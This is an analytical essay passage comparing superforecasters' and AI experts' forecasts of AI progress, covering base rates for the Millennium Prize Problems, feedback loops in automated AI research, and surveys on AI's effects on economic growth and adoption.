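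The record of steady 2% growth is probably the better guide while AI mainly helps people work, because electricity and computers did the same. It becomes a less reliable guide as AI comes closer to replacing workers, since no earlier technology did that across the whole economy. A forecaster who starts from this record therefore still has to judge separately what AI will be able to do.

### A worked example: the Millennium Prize Problems

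Growth forecasts for 2050 or 2100 will take decades to check, but LEAP also asked a question that has a short, countable history and already has a result. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous unsolved problems in mathematics and offered $1 million for each. Grigori Perelman proved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002. In summer 2025, when the other six were still unsolved, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of them by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040.

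One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year. If solutions come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.04*t*). For the 2.5 years from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, the chance is 9.5%. It rises to about 20% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. Adjusting for the fact that only six problems remain makes almost no difference, because only six remained for most of the 25 years too.

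Mayland objected to this reference class. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that mathematicians had been working on these problems long before 2000, and that the problems were about a century old on average. Seven problems that have each been open for 100 years make 700 problem-years with one solution. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the remaining six would be solved by the end of 2027 is about 2%.

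| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution in 25 years | 9.5% | 20% | 46% |
| One solution in 700 problem-years | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| Mayland's own forecast | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The longer count is biased because the institute chose problems that were still unsolved in 2000, so the years before then were bound to contain only failures. Fermat's Last Theorem was as famous as any of the seven and had been open for longer, but it could not be on the list because Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s. Counting from 2000 avoids this bias but leaves only one success for estimating a rate. The usual 95% confidence interval for a rate based on one event is so wide that the chance of a solution by 2030 could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

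Neither count contains any information about AI, either. The forecaster has to lower the figure because a solution found without AI would not qualify, then raise it because AI might make solutions more frequent.

For 2030, the median expert gave 20.4% and the median superforecaster 20.5%, almost exactly what the simple count since 2000 implies. This doesn't prove that forecasters used that count, since different lines of reasoning can produce the same median. For 2040, the experts' median was 60%, higher than the count implies. Murphy and colleagues found wide disagreement among the experts, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. But on this question, superforecasters showed no sign of staying closer to history than experts did.

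Mayland's forecast for 2030 was twice the median. His biggest influence was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland took this fairly seriously. His 2% for 2027 came from the prize rules, not the long count, although the two figures happen to agree.

### What happened in 2026

AI solved two of the problems within eleven weeks. On 8 September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). The problem concerns the equations for fluid flow, and the agents showed that a solution can "blow up", or become infinite, at some point. Hassabis's estimate was off by only a few months, although a different company solved the problem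 first.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different checking programs.

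Other forecasters had not predicted this, even shortly beforehand. The 17 people who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035, although their question was stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035.

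The mathematics is clearer than how LEAP's question will resolve for 2027. A "yes" requires credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced the solution without it.

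The human role in both proofs should not be an obstacle. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together, but the question allows for that. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI will not claim the $1 million, but this doesn't matter either because the question doesn't mention an award.

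It is unclear what counts as a report by the institute. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute will not consider a solution until two years after its publication in a suitable outlet, and then only if mathematicians generally accept it. Mayland nearly ruled out 2027 because he took "solved" to mean solved under these rules, and on that reading neither 2026 proof can count by then. Even 2030 is not certain, since the institute took seven years after the publication of Perelman's proof to announce that it had met the conditions for the prize.

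The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, describes the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a moment of enormous historic significance. It also says that mathematicians still have to reach a "rigorous human understanding" of the proof, and it contains no decision about a prize. If FRI accepts a statement like this as a credible report, the 2027 question could resolve as "yes". If FRI requires a decision under the prize rules, Mayland's 2% will prove an excellent forecast of how the question resolves, even though it was a poor guide to what AI could do.

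The base rate failed badly. If solutions had kept arriving at 0.04 a year, the chance of two or more between July 2025 and late November 2026 would have been about one in 700. The rate came from years when only people could solve such problems, and it stopped applying when AI systems could solve them too. Davidson makes the same argument about the 2% growth record, so the result gives his side some support. The support is limited because a proof is finished once someone has checked it, while faster economic growth also requires factories, customers and permits.

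The forecasts made beforehand are more informative about the disagreement between the two groups than the result is. AI experts knew far more than most superforecasters about how quickly the systems were improving at mathematics, but their median forecast for 2030 was no higher. The economists who expected growth to stay near its trend also appealed to history. Base rates may well explain why forecasts of AI's effects are cautious, but on these questions they made experts and superforecasters about equally cautious.

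## Doubt that automated AI research will cause a sudden speed-up

AI could break the pattern of steady growth if it began to speed up its own development. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines than people can. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop of specialists, describes disagreement over how close AI is to speeding up its own development. Some observers think AI companies are on their way to automating their research completely, and that capabilities might then improve very rapidly. Others see AI as one more software tool for researchers.

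A superforecaster who expects less acceleration than an expert might doubt either that AI will become good enough at research or that even very good AI researchers would speed things up much. A small 2025 pilot study by METR and FRI partly separates these doubts. Some arithmetic on how the feedback would work makes its results easier to interpret.

### How the feedback loop works

Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* describes how AI systems help researchers write code, analyse papers and generate training data. If AI systems became able to do all of the research, they would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more AI researchers or more capable ones. Those researchers would then look for further improvements, so each round would start with more research capacity than the last. But each round would also need more research to achieve the same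 gain, because the easiest discoveries would already have been made. Progress would speed up if research capacity grew faster than the difficulty of new discoveries, and slow down if it didn't.

Economists summarise this with the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research ever done on it doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling total research makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, total research has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

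Assume AI does all the research, its research speed is proportional to its software efficiency, and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but AI now does research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones go as follows.

| Doubling | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
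|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |

When *r* is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 41 months, much as output becomes infinite in Roodman's model of the world economy. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so something would have to stop the process.

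*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models how far software can improve before it reaches its limits and the losses from running many AI researchers in parallel. A thousand copies of a system won't achieve a thousand times as much as one, because they may duplicate each other's work and some steps can't start until others have finished.

Their model also includes the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, which can produce a burst of progress even if the feedback loop fades. Suppose software used to double in efficiency every year, and AI researchers start out ten times faster than the people they replace. With *r* at 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the next four take 1.2, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 months. That is 18 months for progress that would have taken four years at the old pace. A forecaster can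 therefore expect a sharp temporary acceleration without believing in an "intelligence explosion" that feeds on itself.

Nobody knows which column of the table is closest to the truth. Researchers have minimal empirical understanding of these feedback loops, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

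### What could hold the loop back

AI may take over most of the research without taking over all of it, and then the remaining work limits the gain. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days become 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster overall. If AI speeds up only half of the work, the project takes 55 days and goes about 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise these figures above 5 and 2. In general:

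overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share. If *s* is 10, AI would have to speed up about 74% of the work to make research three times faster overall. Raising the share from 80% to 95% would nearly double the overall speed-up, from 3.6 times to 6.9 times. People who agree about most of what AI can do may therefore expect very different speeds if they disagree about the last few tasks.

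The formula assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work, so it can underestimate the speed-up. If writing code takes almost no time while large experiments stay slow, researchers can write more code to learn more from each experiment, or test ideas on small models first.

Large experiments are probably the most serious bottleneck, because they need chips, which better algorithms don't create. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. They also point out that it can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model.

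The supply of computing power can determine whether the loop speeds up at all. Suppose doubling the ability of AI researchers makes research only 41% faster, because their experiments have to share the same chips. When *r* is 2, which gave runaway progress in the table, each doubling of efficiency also needs 41% more research than the one before. The two effects cancel, so every doubling takes 12 months and progress doesn't accelerate.

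More chips would loosen this limit, but companies can't increase the supply suddenly. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a chip factory takes three to five years. They also estimate that the computing power for the largest training runs already costs about $500 million, and that the next generation will cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If investors lost confidence, computing power would grow more slowly just when AI researchers needed more of it.

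Progress in some earlier technologies sped up and in others stalled, so past cases don't show whether automated AI research will cause a sudden speed-up. Bengio and colleagues include scenarios for 2030, each with a historical analogue, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. One analogue is DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as scientists developed new methods. Another is passenger aircraft, whose speed rose greatly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

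Detailed models of how AI speeds up AI research don't settle whether there will be a sudden speed-up either. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that improvements to the group's model since April 2025 had moved its median date for fully automated coding by roughly three to five years. Most of the shift came from treating AI's effect on AI research differently, and the modelling changes affected the group's views more than new evidence about AI did. This gives a generalist a reason not to put much weight on any one such model, but not a reason to expect slow progress, since the models' errors could go in either direction.

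### The question in the METR–FRI pilot

METR and FRI published the results of their pilot in August 2025. They surveyed ten superforecasters and eight "AI forecasting domain experts" with experience in machine-learning research or in forecasting AI progress. METR acknowledges that these experts do not represent AI experts in general.

The main question concerned effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional computing power. The increase from an old model to a new one is how many times as much computing power developers would have needed to match the new model using the old model's algorithms, with about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. If the new model uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

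Participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much within two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. At that rate, progress that used to take a year would take four months. OpenAI released both its first GPT model and GPT-4 during those six years.

This threefold acceleration would require cubing the yearly growth factor of effective compute, because it grows by multiplication and six years of growth would have to fit into two. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing power used in training has been growing about fivefold a year and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. If those rates held for all six years, effective compute grew 15-fold a year, or about 11 million-fold (15⁶) in total. Reaching the same total in two years would take growth of 3,375-fold (15³) a year.

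If the supply of computing power kept growing only fivefold a year, algorithms would have to provide the other 675-fold. That is nearly six years of algorithmic progress every year at the ordinary threefold annual rate (3⁶ is 729). The threefold figure is uncertain, and rates from twofold to sixfold are consistent with the data. Across that range, algorithms would have to improve about five to eight times as fast as before. Steady fivefold growth is the relevant case because both groups thought the growth of physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much. They considered a rapid acceleration most likely in post-training, the techniques developers use to improve a model after its initial training.

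The deadline adds to the difficulty, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, less than a year and a half after METR published the results. Someone certain that the feedback loop would take off in 2029 should have answered close to 0%, so a low forecast does not necessarily mean that the forecaster rejected the feedback argument.

It would also be hard to tell whether a speed-up had happened. Researchers have often treated two models as equally good if they predict text equally well, but this misses the gains from post-training, including those behind reasoning models. The pilot instead relied on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value using benchmarks and other investigations. METR found signs in the rationales that some participants had still understood the concepts differently.

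### Forecasts of research speed

The experts' median probability of threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about research speed.

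Nearly all of the movement came from the superforecasters, apparently because they were less sure than the experts that AI would soon outperform people on month-long projects. Suppose one superforecaster held both median forecasts of threefold acceleration, 8% overall and 18% if AI reaches that level, and thought the acceleration could not happen otherwise. Those forecasts would imply a 44% chance that AI will reach that level in time (0.08 ÷ 0.18). The same calculation for an expert gives 98% (0.20 ÷ 0.205).

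But the experts may just have considered the projects uninformative about acceleration. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to succeed or fail, and expects a 20.5% chance of acceleration if it succeeds and 19.5% if it fails, will also give 20% overall. The published medians are consistent with both explanations. They also come from different people answering different questions, so they need not combine as one person's probabilities would.

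Participants also considered what would follow if AI did well on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents had done better than people at two-hour tasks on the benchmark but worse at eight-hour ones. Neither group thought that a score above human level would be strong evidence about acceleration. Many participants already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027, so seeing it happen would give them little reason to change their minds.

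Some also doubted that the test measured the right skills. One wrote that developers would train their systems for the test, perhaps unintentionally, so a high score might not reflect broad ability. Another thought that speeding up AI research a lot would require novelty and open-ended planning, which RE-Bench captures poorly. This might explain why month-long projects swayed the superforecasters when RE-Bench didn't, though the projects differ from the benchmark in more than length.

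The gap reopened under a stronger assumption, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The pilot's experts then considered threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical. Since the assumption comes close to saying that AI has this ability, superforecasters who still gave low odds must have doubted the panel's judgement or the feedback loop, for example because they expected a shortage of computing power or too little time before 2029. METR's conclusion therefore holds for month-long projects but doesn't extend to full automation, where the feedback argument is supposed to be strongest.

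These forecasts come from only 18 people, eight experts and ten superforecasters. If the experts were a random sample from some larger group, the range from their second-lowest answer to their second-highest would have about a 93% chance of containing that group's median. That range could be very wide, since participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. The difference between the experts' 20% and the superforecasters' 8% could easily be due to who happened to be recruited. The superforecasters' rise from 8% to 18% is somewhat better evidence because the same ten people gave both forecasts, although its size could also change with a few different recruits.

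LEAP gives a reason to doubt that experts in general are so much more confident than superforecasters about AI's research abilities. The two groups mostly agreed in wave 4, in which the Forecasting Research Institute included the hard programming test as an indicator of whether AI could actively help improve AI. The pilot's experts may have expected more of AI than most experts do.

Results on the same test suggest that capability forecasts were too low. The median LEAP expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. If doubt about capabilities kept superforecasters' forecasts of acceleration low in the pilot, results like this should have raised them. Evidence of acceleration inside AI companies came in 2026, too late for anyone in the pilot to use.

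### Forecasts of the consequences

The pilot's participants disagreed far more about how faster AI progress would affect the world. They gave forecasts for four extreme events that METR chose as broad signs of extremely rapid growth or instability, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. World energy use normally changes by a percent or two a year, and it fell by only about 4% in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy.

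For every event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%, at least 36 times as high. These medians don't come from one or two outliers, because at least five of the ten superforecasters must have given each event less than 0.5%, and at least four of the eight experts must have given it more than 18%. The exact figures are as fragile as the others in the pilot, but a difference this large is harder to attribute to the choice of participants.

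The gap between the two groups remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Both groups raised their probabilities for the events by similar proportions, but this adds little to a very small probability. If both forecasts doubled, for example, 0.4% would become 0.8% and 20% would become 40%, widening the difference from about 20 percentage points to about 39.

In their rationales, participants interpreted the assumption of threefold acceleration differently. Experts generally took it to imply AGI, which they expected to change energy use massively. Superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would change energy use that much or cause disasters on the scale of COVID-19, because they expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention to prevent this.

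The experts' inference is reasonable, since repeating the progress from before the first GPT to after GPT-4, starting from the systems of 2025 or 2026, would be an enormous change. But effective compute measures the inputs and efficiency of AI development, and the question did not stipulate AGI. A system could improve that much and still be unable to do some kinds of work.

This difference in interpretation probably explains only a small part of the gap. Suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that threefold acceleration means AGI, and that energy use has a 1% chance of doubling with AGI and no chance without it. Their forecast would be 0.5%. If they accepted the experts' view that acceleration implies AGI, it would rise to 1%, still far below 18%. To agree with the experts, they would also have to change their mind about what AGI would do.

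Physical barriers are a strong argument against world energy use doubling in a year. The world would have to add as much energy production in twelve months as it has now, along with machines to use it. Even if AI could design power stations in minutes, somebody would still have to make the steel, pour the concrete and connect the stations to the grid. Someone who expects AGI to direct large numbers of robots could reply that construction would speed up too, though the first robots would have to come from existing factories.

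The argument is weaker for the other events. A war or a pandemic could halve energy use, and neither requires much construction. The superforecasters gave these other events less than a 0.5% chance too, so they must also have thought that AI was unlikely to cause a disaster on that scale, or that people would prevent it.

Superforecasters could give such low forecasts and still expect AI to change a great deal. An economy that grew by 10% a year would more than double in eight years, but its energy use need not double in any single year. The pilot's events are too extreme to show whether superforecasters also doubted that AI would have more moderate economic effects, such as growth of this kind.

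## Doubt that capable AI will quickly change the economy

Even someone who expects AI to become extremely capable can doubt that it will soon raise economic growth. The METR–FRI pilot could not show how many superforecasters hold this view, because its questions covered only extreme events. Karger and colleagues asked about ordinary statistics such as growth, productivity and employment. They also had everyone make forecasts that assumed the same level of AI capability, so any remaining disagreement should be about economics.

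### The three scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. It included 38 superforecasters, 52 AI experts (industry and policy professionals combined), 69 economists and 401 members of the public.

The researchers described three states AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, does half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and unloads dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it does almost all freelance programming jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and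 runs robots that can help in any home or factory. In all three scenarios, an ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

Participants estimated the chance that a panel of experts would pick each scenario as the closest match to reality. They then forecast each statistic for 2030 and 2050 four times, once unconditionally and once under each scenario. For growth rates, the 2050 figure is the average over 2045–2049.

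The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not its progress over the next 20 years, so a forecast for 2050 under the rapid scenario still depends partly on how much further the forecaster expects AI to advance.

### Agreement about 2030 and a gap by 2050

Superforecasters gave the slow scenario an average probability of 45%, the moderate one 42.4% and the rapid one 12.6%. AI experts gave them 38.1%, 45.9% and 16.1%. Superforecasters expected slower progress, but the two groups differed by less than seven percentage points on each scenario.

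Their median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were the same, at 2.5% a year unconditionally and 3.7% under rapid progress. They disagreed more about the longer term. The table gives median forecasts for 2050.

| | Superforecasters, unconditional | AI experts, unconditional | Superforecasters, rapid progress | AI experts, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.5% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
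| Growth in labour productivity per year | 2.1% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Growth in total factor productivity per year | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Work hours that generative AI assists | 20% | 30% | 33% | 60% |
| Labour force participation | 58.2% | 59.7% | 54.6% | 54.0% |
| Wealth of the richest 10% of households | 74.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.1% |

Over 20 years, annual growth of 4.0% would make the economy 2.2 times as large, compared with 2.8 times at 5.3%. The groups differed most in their highest forecasts. Under rapid AI progress, a quarter of the AI experts expected annual growth of at least 10%, while the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 5%.

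Economists were more cautious than either group, with a median forecast of 3.5% under rapid progress. Doubt about AI's effect on growth is therefore common among people who study growth for a living. A comparison with economists alone would have shown superforecasters expecting more growth, the reverse of the usual gap.

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amount of labour and equipment can't explain, so it comes closer to measuring better technology and organisation. Under rapid progress, the groups' forecasts differed by 1.5 percentage points for labour productivity growth but by only 0.3 points for total factor productivity growth. This suggests that AI experts expected much of the extra growth to come from more computers, robots and other equipment.

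Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed most about adoption. Assuming that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030, superforecasters still expected it to assist only a third of work hours in 2050, while AI experts expected 60%. The superforecasters' lower figure probably reflects an expectation of slower adoption. The figure could also be low because AI had taken over the jobs it used to assist and left people with work it can't help with, but superforecasters did not expect AI to remove more people from the workforce than the AI experts did.

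Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in early 2025. Superforecasters expected the speed of AI progress to affect it less than AI experts did. Their median forecast for 2050 was 4.5 points lower with rapid progress than with slow progress, compared with 5.7 points for the experts. When no speed of progress was specified, superforecasters expected the larger fall, but they expected a fall to 59.1% even if AI progressed slowly, probably because the population is ageing. A minority of superforecasters expected a much larger fall. With rapid progress, a quarter of them forecast participation below 36%, while a quarter of AI experts forecast it below 44%.

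In February 2026 Karger and colleagues gave a shorter version of the survey to LEAP's panel, and 54 superforecasters and 126 AI experts answered the growth questions. The gap under rapid progress was twice as large as before, with superforecasters expecting growth of 3.4% around 2050 and AI experts 6.0%. Without assuming rapid progress, the medians were again 2.5% for superforecasters and 3.0% for AI experts. Economists expected 4.0% under rapid progress, this time more than superforecasters, so the order of those two groups is not reliable. Superforecasters and AI experts also switched order on labour force participation, expecting 60.0% and 59.0% in 2050. In both surveys, though, superforecasters expected rapid AI progress to change growth and participation less than AI experts did.

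### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

In October 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham wrote of the widely differing forecasts of AI's effect on growth, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought people disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve, and much less about how quickly firms would adopt it or how well it could replace human work. Karger and colleagues measured both kinds of disagreement and reached the opposite conclusion.

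They illustrate their method with two invented forecasters, A and B, who predict growth in 2030.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth with rapid progress | Growth otherwise | Expected growth | Expected growth after swapping chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.76% | 3.84% |

Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth with it and 2% without it, for an overall forecast of 4.4%. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth with it and 2.4% without it, for an overall forecast of 2.76%. If they swapped their chances of rapid progress and kept their growth estimates, A's forecast would fall to 2.6% and B's would rise to 3.84%. They therefore disagree mostly about how likely rapid AI progress is, as Cunningham thought real forecasters did.

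To measure this for a whole group, the researchers pool everyone's forecasts and calculate the variance, which is the average squared distance of the possible outcomes from their mean. Most of the variance usually comes from each person's own uncertainty. The rest comes from disagreement about how likely rapid progress is and about how much growth to expect with or without it. For A and B, disagreement about the chance of rapid progress makes up 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth with or without it makes up 3%.

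Disagreement about the chance of rapid AI progress accounted for little of the variance in actual forecasts of growth around 2050. Among superforecasters, it made up 0.3%, compared with 18.2% for disagreement about growth within a scenario. Among AI experts, the figures were 0.4% and 31.1%.

Disagreement about the chance of rapid AI progress had so little effect on growth forecasts partly because few people considered such progress likely. The middle half of superforecasters gave it a 5% to 15% chance. Superforecasters' median forecasts imply that rapid progress would add about 1.6 percentage points to growth, so raising its probability from 5% to 15% adds only 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16 points to expected growth.

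The result is weaker evidence of doubt about AI's effects than it first appears, because about two thirds of the superforecasters' 18.2% comes from disagreement about growth *without* rapid AI progress. That disagreement can reflect different views on ageing, trade wars or climate change as well as on AI.

The method also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of the two is likelier as disagreement about economics. This makes little difference for superforecasters. The middle half of them gave slow progress a 30% to 66% chance, and their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.4 points apart. Moving 36 percentage points of probability between the scenarios changes expected growth by about 0.14 points, while their disagreement within scenarios had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points.

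Cunningham could still be right about the wider debate. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may have missed people with the most extreme beliefs about AI capabilities. Two people who agree completely about the economics might still make very different forecasts if one expects AI to go far beyond the rapid scenario and the other expects little progress.

The decomposition also cannot explain the gap between superforecasters and AI experts, because the researchers calculated it within each group. It shows why superforecasters disagree with one another. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the gap between the groups comes mostly from their growth forecasts for each scenario, rather than the probabilities they assign to the scenarios. Weighting each group's median growth forecasts for 2050 by its average scenario probabilities gives 2.6% for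 superforecasters and 3.7% for AI experts. If superforecasters adopted only the AI experts' probabilities, their figure would rise to 2.7%. If they instead adopted only the AI experts' growth forecasts, it would rise to 3.5%.

Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from differences in what the groups expect within each scenario. Almost two thirds of the rise to 3.5% comes from the moderate scenario, in which AI experts expected growth of 4.0% and superforecasters 2.6%, so the disagreement extends beyond superhuman AI. The calculation is approximate, and the AI experts' actual unconditional median was 3.0%, not 3.7%.

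It is less clear that the groups disagree about economics. AI experts might expect more growth around 2050 because they expect AI to keep improving through the 2030s and 2040s, which the scenarios allow. The groups' identical growth forecasts for 2025–2029 are consistent with this. Later improvement is a harder way to explain their forecasts for 2030, when, under rapid progress, superforecasters expected AI to assist 15% of work hours and AI experts expected 25%. At least some of the disagreement is about how quickly people will use AI that already exists.

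### Lags, bottlenecks and historical trends

The economists most often explained modest growth despite capable AI by saying that new technologies spread slowly. According to Karger and colleagues, some cited electricity, cars and personal computers, which came into use decades before they noticeably raised productivity. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, but much more once they rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines.

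Even if AI greatly increases output, it can add little to annual growth if firms adopt it slowly. Suppose AI will eventually raise output by 50%. If firms adopt it over five years, it adds about 8.4 percentage points to growth in each of those years. The annual addition falls to about 1.6 points if adoption takes 25 years, and to about 1.0 point if it takes 40.

Official statistics may also understate the early benefits. A firm that retrains its staff and reorganises its work is investing, but the national accounts don't record the result as an asset. Measured productivity is then too low at first and too high later, when the investment pays off. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, and some participants used it to justify low forecasts for 2030.

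Other participants expected physical bottlenecks, such as shortages of chips or energy and the years it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories. Some economists doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, since none has done so.

Several superforecasters gave similar reasons for expecting slow change. One wrote that no business would risk disaster to convert to AI quickly, and that many business leaders would struggle to imagine how to use it. Another expected companies to invest heavily well before they saw any economic gains. But one superforecaster expected AGI to have replaced human workers by 2050, and so gave a median forecast of zero for labour force participation that year.

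Karger and colleagues found that the groups gave broadly similar reasons for their GDP forecasts, so superforecasters were not alone in their concern about diffusion. But superforecasters were the only group whose leading reason was past growth. They were also the only group whose main reason for their forecasts of total factor productivity was its historical rate. The researchers used a language model to tag and count the reasons, so small differences between groups may not mean much, but superforecasters' greater emphasis on history appeared on both questions.

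This is better evidence than the Millennium Prize forecasts that superforecasters rely more on base rates. It also makes base rates and slow diffusion hard to separate as explanations. Past growth rates already reflect how long firms took to adopt electricity and computers, so a forecaster who starts from those rates assumes similar delays, even without mentioning them.

A delay in adoption alone would not explain why the gap is larger in 2050 than in 2030. If AI reached the rapid scenario in 2030 and firms took 20 years to adopt it, much of the extra growth would come in the 2040s. AI experts' median forecast under rapid progress fits this, rising from 3.7% in 2025–2029 to 5.3% in 2045–2049. The superforecasters' median also starts at 3.7% but rises only to 4.0%. They probably expected adoption to take much longer than 20 years, or AI's total effect to be smaller. One superforecaster thought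 rapid progress would produce a boom by 2030, but that mass layoffs and data centres' energy use would eventually harm the economy more than higher productivity helped it.

Karger and colleagues also worry that participants stayed too close to past values because the survey displayed them prominently. This could help explain why every group's forecasts were so moderate. It could also explain the gap between superforecasters and AI experts, but only if the display influenced superforecasters more, which is possible because they have learned to start from base rates. However, one of the largest gaps was on AI-assisted work hours, for which the survey had almost no history to display beyond an estimate of 3.35% for 2024.

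### Self-driving taxis and AI-discovered drugs

If superforecasters generally expect AI to spread slowly, they should forecast less adoption than experts do in particular industries. Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's panel two questions in 2025, among others, that can be used to check this. One result fits the prediction and the other contradicts it.

The median superforecaster predicted that self-driving cars would provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert predicted 20%. The answer depended mainly on how fast companies could build cars, get permits and open in new places.

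The share would have to keep roughly doubling every year to get from 0.27% at the end of 2024 to 20% in 2030. To reach the median superforecaster's 8%, it would have to grow by about 76% a year. The median superforecaster therefore expected growth to slow, unlike Mayland, the superforecaster who extended the trend. Expecting practical obstacles can explain the lower median, as can using a reference class of technologies that took longer to spread, but recent growth in the number of trips can't.

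The median superforecaster expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of drug sales in 2040, while the median expert expected 25%. This is surprising if superforecasters expect slow diffusion, because a new drug often takes ten years or more to get from discovery to approval, and AI can't make patients in a clinical trial respond any faster.

The later date probably doesn't explain the difference. Fifteen years gives AI more time to spread than five, but superforecasters also gave much lower forecasts than AI experts for assisted work hours in 2050, which is later still.

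A better explanation may be that AI can change how companies discover drugs without changing what happens afterwards. An AI-discovered drug goes through the same trials and is prescribed in the same way as any other. Slow trials would also hold back competing drugs, which matters because the forecast was for a share of sales. By contrast, self-driving taxis need new fleets and permits, and AI at work requires millions of people to change how they do their jobs. Superforecasters may doubt that changes like these will happen quickly, but readily accept that a few research departments will adopt a useful tool.

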